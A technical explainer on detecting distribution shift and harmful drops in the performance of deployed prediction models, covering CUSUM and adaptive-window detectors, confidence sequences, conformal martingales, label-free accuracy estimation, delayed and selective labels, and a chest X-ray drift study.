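These run lengths assume independent, normally distributed readings with a known average and standard deviation. Squared errors are far from normal, because most are small and a few are very large. Normal readings would exceed a limit three standard deviations above the average once in 740 days, while squares of normal residuals exceed it once in 45 days.

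Hawkins proposed a remedy in 1981. Let y be the day's residual, actual demand minus forecast, again standardised against the reference period. Then

v = (√|y| − 0.822) / 0.349

has nearly a standard normal distribution, and its average rises when the residuals become more spread out. A CUSUM of v with k = 0.25 and h = 6 gives a false alarm about every 251 readings and detects a 50% rise in the residuals' standard deviation in about 19. A chart of single values of v with the same false alarm rate takes 103.

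Hawkins recommended keeping a CUSUM of y alongside the CUSUM of v. In the city whose offices closed, both charts would signal, and the sum for negative residuals would keep growing because actual demand is below the forecast every day. In the city whose demand became erratic, the chart of y might cross its limit briefly, while the chart of v would cross its limit and stay above it. An operator can therefore use the two charts to help judge whether the model needs correcting or demand has become harder to predict.

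The reference average and standard deviation are estimates, and small mistakes in them matter. If the utility underestimates the standard deviation by 10%, the CUSUM's run length to a false alarm drops from 465 readings to about 195, according to a standard approximation. To allow for this, Gandy and Kvaløy resample the reference data many times and choose a limit wide enough to achieve the intended run length with 90% probability. In the chapter's example, with 100 reference readings, this raises L from 2.938 to 3.384. They found that the wider limits lengthen detection delays only slightly.

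### Adaptive windows

To choose k or λ, an operator has to guess how large or how fast the change will be. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed ADWIN to avoid that guess. It keeps a window of recent errors that grows while the stream looks stable. As readings arrive, it splits the window at different points and compares the average error in the older and newer parts. If the averages differ by more than chance would plausibly allow, ADWIN signals a change and drops the older part. It detects a large jump after a few readings, but a small one takes longer because the window must first grow to contain enough data. Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

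After an alarm, ADWIN uses the new error level as its baseline, so an operator who wants to know whether the old regime has returned also has to keep data from the original reference period.

ABCD, the detector by Heyden and colleagues, applies the same idea to reconstruction error. It trains an autoencoder or PCA model on the first 100 observations, freezes it, and records the error on each new observation. At each step it considers up to 20 places to divide the record. Suppose a division leaves n₁ errors before it and n₂ after, with variances σ₁² and σ₂², and no error is further than M from its expected value. If the expected error hasn't changed, Bernstein's inequality limits the probability that the two averages differ by ε or more:

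Pr ≤ 2 exp(−n₁(κε)² / (2(σ₁² + κMε/3))) + 2 exp(−n₂((1 − κ)ε)² / (2(σ₂² + (1 − κ)Mε/3)))

The bound holds for any κ between 0 and 1, and ABCD uses κ = n₂/(n₁ + n₂). It sets ε to the observed difference and finds the division with the smallest bound. If that bound is below 5%, ABCD raises an alarm, discards the data from before the change and trains a new model on the rest.

The inequality requires independent errors and a correct M. When every input lies between 0 and 1, M = 1 is safe, but Heyden and colleagues found it far too conservative and used 0.1. The choice affects the detection delay. For a change of 0.1 in the average error with a standard deviation of 0.1, ABCD needs at least 32 errors from before the change if M is 1, and by the same formula only 10 if M is 0.1. The bound also applies to one division chosen in advance, whereas ABCD takes the smallest bound from up to 20 divisions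 and repeats the search with every observation. The chance of ever raising a false alarm can therefore exceed 5%, although Bernstein's inequality is conservative, which partly offsets this.

The experiments used ten streams with known change points. Many came from classification datasets sorted by label. In one, a phone's motion sensors recorded one activity and then another, with a change every 1,768 observations on average. The table gives averages over the datasets, using each method's best settings.

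| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall | Average delay (observations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD with autoencoder | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 250 |
| ABCD with kernel PCA | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 312 |
| ABCD with PCA | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 442 |
| D3 (classifier separating old data from new) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 251 |
| Wasserstein distance between windows | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 626 |
| AdwinK (ADWIN on each variable) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 400 |
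| IKS (Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each variable) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 24 |

IKS has the shortest delay because it raises alarms almost constantly. ABCD's advantage is that nearly all its alarms are correct. But the scoring counted any alarm before the next change as a success, even one more than a thousand observations late. Sorting by label also produces larger changes than most operators will face.

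Averaged over many settings, the autoencoder version of ABCD had a recall of 0.78 with adaptive windows, 0.40 with fixed-length sliding windows and 0.21 with a fixed reference window. The sliding windows had shorter delays, 207 observations compared with 456 for adaptive windows, partly because they missed the small changes that take longest to detect. ABCD also estimates each change's severity from the rise in error, but the autoencoder version's estimates had a correlation of only 0.37 with the true severity.

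### Seasons and correlated errors

Many error series are seasonal. Suppose the city's forecasts are worse in winter, with errors half a standard deviation above the yearly average. A CUSUM can't distinguish this from a lasting shift of 0.5, which it detects after 38 days on average, so it would raise an alarm most winters even though nothing had changed from one year to the next. Standardising each day's error against the same season in earlier years avoids this.

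Correlation between successive errors causes false alarms all year round. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 from one day to the next and halves with each further day. The average of 30 such errors has a standard deviation about 1.7 times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. If a utility assumed independence and set its limit at three standard errors, the average would exceed that limit in about 4% of ordinary months instead of 0.13%.

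A forecaster that captures the dependence between days avoids most of the false alarms caused by correlated errors. Otherwise, the utility can run the chart over a long stretch of the reference period and raise the alarm threshold h until false alarms are rare enough. The errors have to stay in their original order, since shuffling them would remove the correlation.

Khamesi, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *Online Changepoint Detection via Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, built a detector for seasonal data. Dynamic mode decomposition looks for a linear rule, x_{t+1} ≈ Ax_t, that carries a system from each state to the next, and keeps only the few strongest patterns, each with its own frequency and rate of growth. A linear rule can describe a regular cycle exactly. If x_t is a sine wave that advances by an angle ω at each step, then

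x_{t+1} = 2cos(ω)x_t − x_{t−1}

so two successive values determine the next, and the rule changes if the period does. The detector therefore puts several successive readings into each state.

At every step, the detector fits the rule to a moving window of recent data, rebuilds the window from its beginning and computes the reconstruction error. Because the model is refitted each time, the error tends to rise while the window contains data from both before and after a change, then fall once the old data have left. To reduce the correlation between errors from overlapping windows, Khamesi and colleagues monitor the change in error from one step to the next, using an exponentially weighted average whose baseline also updates. This average equals λ times the difference between the latest error and the weighted average of earlier errors, so the detector responds to sudden rises and falls but could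 miss a slow drift.

On simulated single series, most of them seasonal, the detector had an F1 score of 0.93 with its best settings. The best of its six rivals, an ordinary exponentially weighted average, scored 0.56. Two versions of the detector show the trade-off between delay and false alarms. The version with the best F1 score detected changes in 7.1 steps on average and raised a false alarm about every 4,000 steps. The default version took 9.5 steps and raised a false alarm about every 58,000. These delays exclude the changes each version missed, and the default version missed more.

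The advantage was smaller on real data. The detector's F1 score was 0.50 on motion-sensor recordings, where the best rival scored 0.49, and 0.53 on web traffic, where one rival scored 0.54. The detector did much better only on sequences of digit images, scoring 0.65 against 0.21. Khamesi and colleagues suggest that it may have picked up real but subtle changes that the labellers had not marked.

### Repeated tests

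An operator might instead run an ordinary significance test every morning on all the errors so far. Even if each test has only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the tests are repeated. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated coin that came up heads 60% of the time. They calculated a 90% lower confidence bound on that rate at 100 sample sizes from 20 to 1,000. At any one sample size, the usual bound based on the normal distribution was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended. But when they kept recalculating it as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

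Dividing the 10% false alarm allowance among the tests restores the guarantee but slows detection. If each test gets half the allowance of the one before, the 20th is allowed a false alarm rate of about one in ten million. With a test after every 25 readings, the stricter requirement cancels out the benefit of the new data, and the bound never converges to the true rate. If the allowance instead shrinks in proportion to 1/i² for the i-th test, the 20th gets 0.015%. This works better, but the resulting bound was still looser than that of a method designed for continuous monitoring.

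That method is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability, however long monitoring continues. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler betting that a classifier's error rate is above 10%. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it by 2.8 after each wrong prediction and by 0.8 after each correct one. If the error rate is 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality (1939), if a fair game never leaves the gambler in debt, the chance of the money ever reaching c times its starting value is at most 1/c. If the money reaches 20 units, the operator can therefore reject an error rate of 10% or less at the 5% level, without having decided beforehand when to check. This takes about 20 predictions if the true error rate is 30%, and about 110 if it is 20%.

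The gambler plays a separate game for every possible error rate, and the lower confidence bound is the lowest rate the gambler hasn't yet rejected.

### Testing for a rise beyond a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to ask whether a model's performance has worsened by more than a set amount. Let R_S be the model's expected loss on data like the reference period's (the source), and R_T its expected loss in use (the target). The null hypothesis is

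R_T ≤ R_S + ε_tol

where ε_tol is the tolerance, such as five percentage points of accuracy. Under this hypothesis, a shift that leaves the error unchanged, lowers it or raises it by less than the tolerance is benign. The operator can also set a relative tolerance, or a fixed limit such as 80% accuracy.

The test calculates an upper confidence bound U_S on the reference loss once, from a labelled sample that wasn't used for training. As outcomes arrive, it updates a lower confidence sequence L_t for the new loss, and it raises an alarm when

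L_t > U_S + ε_tol

A false alarm can occur only if one of the bounds is wrong. If U_S has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and L_t has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. A CUSUM's guarantee is much weaker, because it is certain to raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

The guarantee needs a bounded loss, such as the Brier score or a score of 0 or 1 for right and wrong predictions. Log loss doesn't qualify, and squared error qualifies only if demand and the forecasts have known limits. The reference sample must be independent draws from one distribution. Later observations must also be independent, but their distribution may keep changing. If it does change, R_T becomes the running average of the expected loss since monitoring began, and the test needs a different confidence sequence because the betting version assumes a constant average.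 Daily electricity errors are often correlated, so the guarantee wouldn't automatically cover them.

In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used two overlapping classes and a classifier that was optimal when 25% of cases belonged to class 1. They then varied that share, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the rise in error. Their set-up implies an initial error rate of 12.7%, which falls to 8.7% if class 1 shrinks to 10% of cases and rises to 30% if it grows to 90%. The shift becomes harmful when class 1 passes about 44% of cases, which takes the error rate above 17.7%. With 1,000 reference cases, U_S was about 2.5 points above the measured error, so the test can be expected to signal only once the error rate passes about 20%. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses detected more of the harmful shifts, and did so sooner.

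In another simulation, the share of class 1 rose by 10 percentage points after every 200 cases until it reached 85%. The test consistently detected the increase, but using a running average delayed detection. The current error rate passed the tolerance after 400 cases, while the running average, which still included the early, easier cases, didn't pass it until about case 940. One solution is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but if each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps.

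Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on real images of clean handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Shifting the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person this looks like the mildest change. Blurring the digit or drawing a zigzag line across it was not consistently harmful. They also tested a model that outputs a set of possible labels for a colour photograph and is meant to include the right one 90% of the time. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

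### Weighted conformal martingales

Conformal test martingales use the same betting argument to detect any change in the data. Each new case gets a score for how strange it is, such as the absolute error of the forecast. Its p-value is the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If the order of the cases carries no information, a condition called exchangeability, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no betting strategy can profit from them on average. A bet on small p-values might multiply the money by 1.5 − p each time. Steady growth is evidence of a change. If the alarm is set at 100 times the starting money, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising it on exchangeable data to 1%. This bet needs at least 12 cases to reach that level, even if every p-value is zero.

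Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such a test responds to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to ignore some of the harmless ones. It adds a second martingale that tracks only the inputs. When this martingale detects a shift, the system trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. It then gives more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones when it calculates p-values. If only the mix of inputs has changed and the weights are right, the p-values are evenly distributed again and the main martingale stays low.

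Its guarantee therefore applies to a different null hypothesis, that the relation between inputs and outcome is unchanged and the estimated weights are exactly correct. If the classifier estimates the weights badly, the martingale can raise an alarm even when the model is working as well as before, and this doesn't count as a false alarm under the guarantee.

The first four versions of the paper also left out a condition, which made the main theorem incorrect. Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample with three observations, and the fifth version adds the condition, called bag sufficiency, which requires that once the past values are known, their order carries no information about the next one. This holds for the covariate shifts in their experiments, where the cases are independent. It would fail for raw daily demand, where yesterday's value is a much better guide to today's than a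 value from last month.

The experiments on harmful shifts used concept shifts in three datasets. The table gives the average number of cases before an alarm. The first two methods were limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The other two are versions that restart, with an average of 20,000 cases before a false alarm.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas, test | Weighted martingale, restarting | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarting |
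|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was three to five times as fast with the stricter guarantee, but the restarting versions were much closer in speed. Part of the difference arises because the martingale tests only whether the scores have changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method tests whether a particular loss has risen, in this case how often the outcome fell outside the predicted range, and it also has to allow for uncertainty in the reference loss.

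Prinster and colleagues also simulated a harmless change in the mix of people in the medical spending data after 500 cases. The predicted ranges still contained the outcome at least 90% of the time, but the standard martingale raised an alarm. The weighted martingale adapted to the change and did not. When they brightened photographs, the weighted martingale raised an alarm only at the most severe level, with 70% of the images altered, while the standard one responded to even the mildest change.

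The two martingales together are meant to identify the cause. An alarm from the main one alone suggests a concept shift, and alarms from both suggest inputs too unusual for reweighting to handle. This worked in simulations with one kind of shift at a time. But in a lockdown, the concept shift in electricity demand soon changed the inputs too, so both martingales could raise alarms, which would then be attributed to unusual inputs.

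## Estimating prediction error when outcomes arrive late

Suppose a bank's model predicts which borrowers will default within a year, and a shift in January makes it much less accurate. The first affected loans don't reach their anniversary until the following January. If an error chart then needs two more months of outcomes to raise an alarm, the bank has lent on bad predictions for 14 months, which is 14,000 loans at 1,000 a month. A faster chart could shorten this delay by at most two months.

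Early outcomes can also mislead. A borrower who stops paying in the third month counts as a default straight away, but the bank can't know that a reliable borrower has repaid until the twelfth month. After three months, the only known outcomes of new loans are therefore defaults. The bank has to compare the share of new loans that default within three months with the same share for older loans, and even that comparison reveals little about later defaults.

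Outcomes arrive late for other models too. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of card fraud, which a company may confirm only after an investigation or a disputed payment. Reconstruction error is available immediately, but it doesn't count wrong predictions, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate prediction error.

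### Outcomes seen only for some cases

Some outcomes never arrive. A bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in school admissions, hiring and bail, where a court can observe reoffending only among the defendants it releases. Medical researchers call a related problem verification bias, which arises when doctors check the results of a diagnostic test only in selected patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

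Suppose 1,000 people apply and the bank approves 800, of whom 40 default, so the bank sees an error rate of 5%. If 120 of the 200 rejected applicants would have repaid, the model made 160 mistakes in all, and its true error rate is 16%. If a shift raised the number of rejected applicants who would have repaid from 120 to 160, the true error rate would rise to 20%, but the bank would still see 5%.

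*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) shows that weighting can correct the estimate when the chance of observing an outcome depends only on recorded inputs. But weighting needs at least a few observed outcomes for every kind of case, and a strict cutoff leaves none for rejected applicants. The paper's solution for hospital alerts is to add some randomness to the decisions. If the bank approved a random 20 of the 200 applicants it would otherwise reject, and 12 repaid, it could count each of the 20 ten times and estimate that 120 of the 200 would repay. The bank would take on about eight extra defaults to get this estimate.

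Without such an experiment, lenders can extrapolate from approved applicants to rejected ones, a practice called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that the data don't determine the average loss here without further assumptions.

### Averaging the model's own probabilities

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without outcomes is to use the model's predicted probabilities. Suppose the model predicts that three applicants will repay, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the expected number of correct predictions is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4 out of 3, an accuracy of 80%. If next month's applicants are harder to judge and get 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the estimate drops to 70%, a year before the outcomes are known.

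The same sums over all applicants can also estimate precision and recall. For example, a predicted repayment with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the expected number of correct repayment predictions and 0.1 to the expected number of wrong ones.

The method fails when the relation between inputs and outcome changes. If rents rise and the three applicants' true chances of repaying drop to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the expected accuracy is 60%. The model's inputs are unchanged, so it still gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the estimate stays at 80%. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) warns that confidence-based estimates may understate changes in performance for this reason.

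Poor calibration causes estimation errors even without a concept shift, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found that average confidence differed from true accuracy by 18 percentage points on natural shifts in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled reference data, cut the gap to 6 points.

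A single calibration constant can make a model's average confidence match its overall accuracy even when its confidence is wrong for every class. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every prediction. It is right in 95% of the cases it assigns to a common class and 45% of those it assigns to a rare one, and a tenth of its predictions are of the rare class. Its overall accuracy is then 90%. If the share of rare-class predictions doubles, accuracy falls to 85%, but average confidence stays at 90%. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore calibrate each class separately and combine several confidence scores. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, they report estimation errors 43% lower than those of earlier methods in real-world classification and over 50% lower in image segmentation.

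### Thresholds and disagreement

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced, estimates accuracy by counting the cases below a confidence threshold instead of treating the model's probabilities as accurate. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled reference cases. The analyst sets the threshold, say 0.62, so that exactly 100 of those cases fall below it, matching the number of mistakes. If 180 of the next 1,000 unlabelled cases fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The cases below the threshold needn't be the mistakes themselves, because the method assumes only that the two counts will stay equal after the shift.

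An analyst can also estimate the error rate by training two models on the same data with different random starting points. The estimate is the share of new cases on which the two models disagree. This can work because the rates of disagreement and error can match. Suppose that, for a certain kind of loan application, 90% of models trained this way predict repayment and 90% of the applicants do repay. Two randomly chosen models disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A randomly chosen model is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 0.18.

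That equality depends on the models' votes matching the true frequencies, and after a shift they may no longer match. If both models rely on the same stand-in feature and it fails, they make the same mistakes and still agree. During a lockdown, for example, two demand forecasters could both predict the demand of an ordinary Tuesday and both be wrong.

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text datasets. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points, after temperature scaling.

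| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Objects of unfamiliar kinds within known categories | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence was best in every row, but its error of 18 points on unfamiliar kinds of object would make it nearly useless on those objects. An operator often can't tell beforehand which row a new shift will resemble.

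The ranking doesn't hold on other data either. In a test on US census data, described below, thresholded confidence was hardly better than assuming no change when estimating accuracy, and worse when estimating two other measures. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that average confidence beat more complex estimators in many simulated covariate shifts, but that the best choice depended heavily on the case.

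### Reweighting old cases

If only the mix of inputs has changed, old cases with known outcomes can stand in for new ones. The analyst gives each old case a weight equal to the new density of its inputs divided by the old density:

E_Q[loss] = E_P[(q(X) / p(X)) × loss]

In the electricity example where hot days went from 10% of all days to 40%, each old hot day gets a weight of 4 and each old mild day a weight of 2/3. The estimated error is then 4.2, the same as the earlier figure for the new mix of days alone. This estimate misses the further rise to 5.4 that came from the changed relation.

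With many inputs, nobody knows the two densities, so analysts usually estimate the weights with a classifier that separates old cases from new, as Prinster and colleagues did. If the two batches are the same size and the classifier gives an old case an 80% chance of being new, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A few old cases can get very large weights, and the estimate then depends mostly on them. Inputs that never occurred in the old data don't count toward the estimate.

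In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) combined reweighting with confidence by using the weights to recalibrate the model's probabilities for the new mix of inputs, then averaging the recalibrated probabilities over the new cases. They tested this method on 959 combinations of census dataset and model. The models learned from 2015 data, the estimators used outcomes from 2016, and the tests covered batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018.

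Each estimate's error was divided by the amount that accuracy normally varies between batches of 2,000. On that scale, assuming no change in accuracy gave an average error of 1.62, plain calibrated confidence 1.08, reweighting 1.04 and the combined method 0.97. Even someone who knew the model's true accuracy would have an average error of about 0.8, because a batch's measured accuracy varies by chance. All three estimators were therefore fairly close to the best possible result and differed little from each other. For the F1 score, the combined method had a larger advantage over assuming no change, with an error of 0.90 compared with 2.53.

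### The same inputs, different error rates

Reweighting is correct under covariate shift, but we can't tell from the inputs alone whether a shift is of that kind. In the earlier example of broken electricity meters, the share of meters reading zero overnight rose from 2.9% to 6.4%. Either a label shift or a covariate shift could produce the same unlabelled readings. Suppose the utility's model labels every meter reading zero as broken. Under label shift, 5% of meters are now broken and the model's error rate is 2.4%. Under covariate shift, a meter reading zero still has a 31% chance of being broken, and the error rate is 4.5%.

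Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, an analyst can determine its accuracy on new inputs only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine the new P(Y | X). So without outcomes or assumptions, no method can rule out a change in P(Y | X). Weaker assumptions can still be useful. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows inputs and outcome frequencies to shift together, but still restricts how they do so.

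### Reproducing a shift on labelled data

Leest and colleagues show what happens when an analyst assumes the wrong kind of shift. Their example is a music service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a database fault replaces some listening counts with zeros, which doesn't affect whether people leave.

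Reweighting treats the drop as a real change in behaviour. Another estimator, optimal transport, matches new cases to similar old ones and assumes that their outcomes haven't changed, which is appropriate when a recording fault caused the drop. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Cause of the drop | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
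|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked well for the cause it assumes but did worse than assuming no change for the other. Assuming no change also beat both estimators when both causes were present.

Their alternative, counterfactual model testing, recreates the observed changes on old data with known outcomes. If logs show that a fault has erased the ages of 60% of customers, the analyst deletes the same share of ages from the old data and fills the gaps as the live system does. The analyst then reweights the old cases to match the current mix of customers, using only inputs the fault didn't affect. Running the model on the altered data estimates its current performance. Repeating the test without the deletions estimates how much a repair would help.

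Leest and colleagues tested this by adding faults to real datasets. With missing data in the subscriber records, the method's average error in estimating AUC was 0.055, compared with 0.071 for reweighting and 0.151 for assuming no change. On loan defaults with missing data, the method cut the error in estimated accuracy from 6.7 percentage points to 1.5, but assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score. These conditions favoured the method because it was given the faults that were present. In a separate test with four simultaneous faults, its errors grew as more of the faults went unidentified.

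Leest and colleagues also followed the subscriber model through 12 simulated weeks in which outcomes took 37 days to arrive. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The researchers couldn't establish the cause. The fall also occurred without the added faults, so recreating those faults could not have revealed it.

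### A second model that predicts errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm for rising error to work without new outcomes. The method trains a second model on labelled data to predict how large the main model's error will be for each input. This can be easier than predicting the outcome. For example, if a loan model does badly on self-employed applicants, the second model only has to learn to recognise those applicants.

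The second model's predictions are rough, so the method uses them only to flag cases likely to have large errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelled cases have large errors, and the second model flags 90 cases, 72 correctly and 18 wrongly. Later it flags 200 of 1,000 new cases. If no more than 18 of these flags are wrong, at least 182 of the new cases have large errors. The more sensitive version of the test compares the 182 with the earlier 72. The test uses confidence sequences to allow for sampling error, so it can run continuously.

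The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of wrong flags doesn't rise. In the experiments, this assumption held only about half the time, although when it failed, the share often rose by less than one percentage point. Like other monitors that use only the inputs, the test also can't detect a pure concept shift.

Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of shifts in four tabular datasets by leaving some kinds of cases out of the training data and gradually bringing them back. They counted a shift as harmful if the same test, run on the true errors, would have raised an alarm. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average predicted error instead detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. Flagging cases worked well even though the second models predicted errors weakly, explaining only 10% to 26% of the variation.

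The method was less sensitive to natural shifts. Amoukou and colleagues trained income models on 2014 census data from individual US states and applied them to other states and years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average predicted error detected only 1% of harmful shifts. The lack of an alarm from such a monitor is therefore weak evidence that a model still works.

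They also compared it with Detectron, which trains a new classifier to agree with the original model on old data and disagree with it on new data. With 3,000 new cases from a health survey, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. The new method detected 63%, and 2% of its alarms were false. Detectron can raise a false alarm even when the original model is perfect, because another classifier may fit the old data equally well and still disagree with the model about new cases outside the range of the old ones.

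### Correcting many guesses with a few outcomes

A small number of true outcomes removes the need for most of these assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the labels of many cases, then measure how far the guesses are off on a few cases with true labels:

estimated error = error against guesses on unlabelled cases + (true error − error against guesses on labelled cases)

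Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the guessed labels on 8% of 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, it disagrees with 9 of the guessed labels and 12 of the true ones. The guesses therefore understate the error by 3 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 8% + 3% = 11%.

If the labelled cases are a random sample of current ones, this estimate is right on average, even if the guesses are bad. Bad guesses make it less precise, so the method also adjusts the weight given to the guesses. With 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, the best weighting reduces the variance by a fraction 15ρ²/16, where ρ is the correlation between the error measured against the guesses and the true error. The reduction is 23% when ρ is 0.5 and 76% when ρ is 0.9.

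Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, and allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, a monitor that used only the labelled cases raised one at about step 800, and a monitor that used no labels never raised one.

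They also monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. Its average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 using labelled cases alone. Better guesses at the labels brought earlier alarms, at step 509 on average when a small model supplied them and at step 450 when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did. The gain is useful but modest, and most of the benefit over a monitor without labels comes from having any true labels.

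This works when labels are expensive but obtainable, as when a specialist has to read a scan. It doesn't help the bank, because nobody can find out today whether a new borrower will default next year. The bank can use early signs such as missed payments, but then it has to assume that missed payments will lead to default as often as they used to.

### How many labelled cases are enough

The number of cases needed to detect a large rise in error is fairly small. Suppose a model's normal error rate is known to be 5%, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The usual approximation for the sample size is

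n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]²

which gives about 150. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal distribution for the 5% and 80% targets. Exact binomial probabilities require slightly more. With 170 cases and an alarm at 14 or more errors, the chance of a false alarm is 4.7% and the chance of detecting the rise is 81%.

Detecting smaller changes takes many more cases, about 3,100 for a rise from 5% to 6%. If the operator also has to estimate the normal rate from a sample, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 340 cases from each period. All these figures are for a single test, so an operator who tests every month needs a stricter limit or a confidence sequence.

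The sample has to be random, which often means checking cases that nobody would otherwise check. The utility could send engineers to 170 randomly chosen meters, including those that seem to work. The bank would have to lend to all 170 applicants in its sample. If it normally rejects a fifth of applicants and 40% of those would default, the sample would include about 34 people it would have rejected and lead to about 14 extra defaults. The bank would also have to wait a year for the final result, but that result would reflect the model's errors on applicants it normally rejects as well as those it approves.

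## Whether an alarm means the model is doing worse

An alarm can correctly signal a change without showing that the model has got worse. Suppose the city utility replaces its thermometers with ones that report to two decimal places instead of one. A test on the raw readings could detect the switch within days, but the demand forecasts would barely move. If the new thermometers also read two degrees too warm, the model would forecast less demand for heating. Those lower forecasts might still be more accurate, if the model had been forecasting too much demand all winter.

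*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) gives these cases separate names. A change is detectable if a test can distinguish the new data from the old. It is relevant if it alters the outputs people use, and harmful if it worsens a stated measure of performance, usually by more than a set tolerance. An analyst can establish detectability by comparing inputs and relevance by comparing outputs, but needs outcomes, or an assumption in place of them, to establish harm.

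### Chest X-rays before and after COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020. Their model detects 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They tuned it on 10,000 images from the first half of 2016 and then froze it. For each image, their monitor combined a 512-number code from an autoencoder with the model's 14 output probabilities. It then tested whether images from two periods plausibly came from the same distribution.

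The model's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed when COVID-19 arrived, but the monitor detected both the arrival of the disease and the end of the first wave, with a delay. Some delay was built in because each comparison needed 500 images from a 30-day period, and when the hospitals were taking fewer X-rays, Kore and colleagues had to use longer periods.

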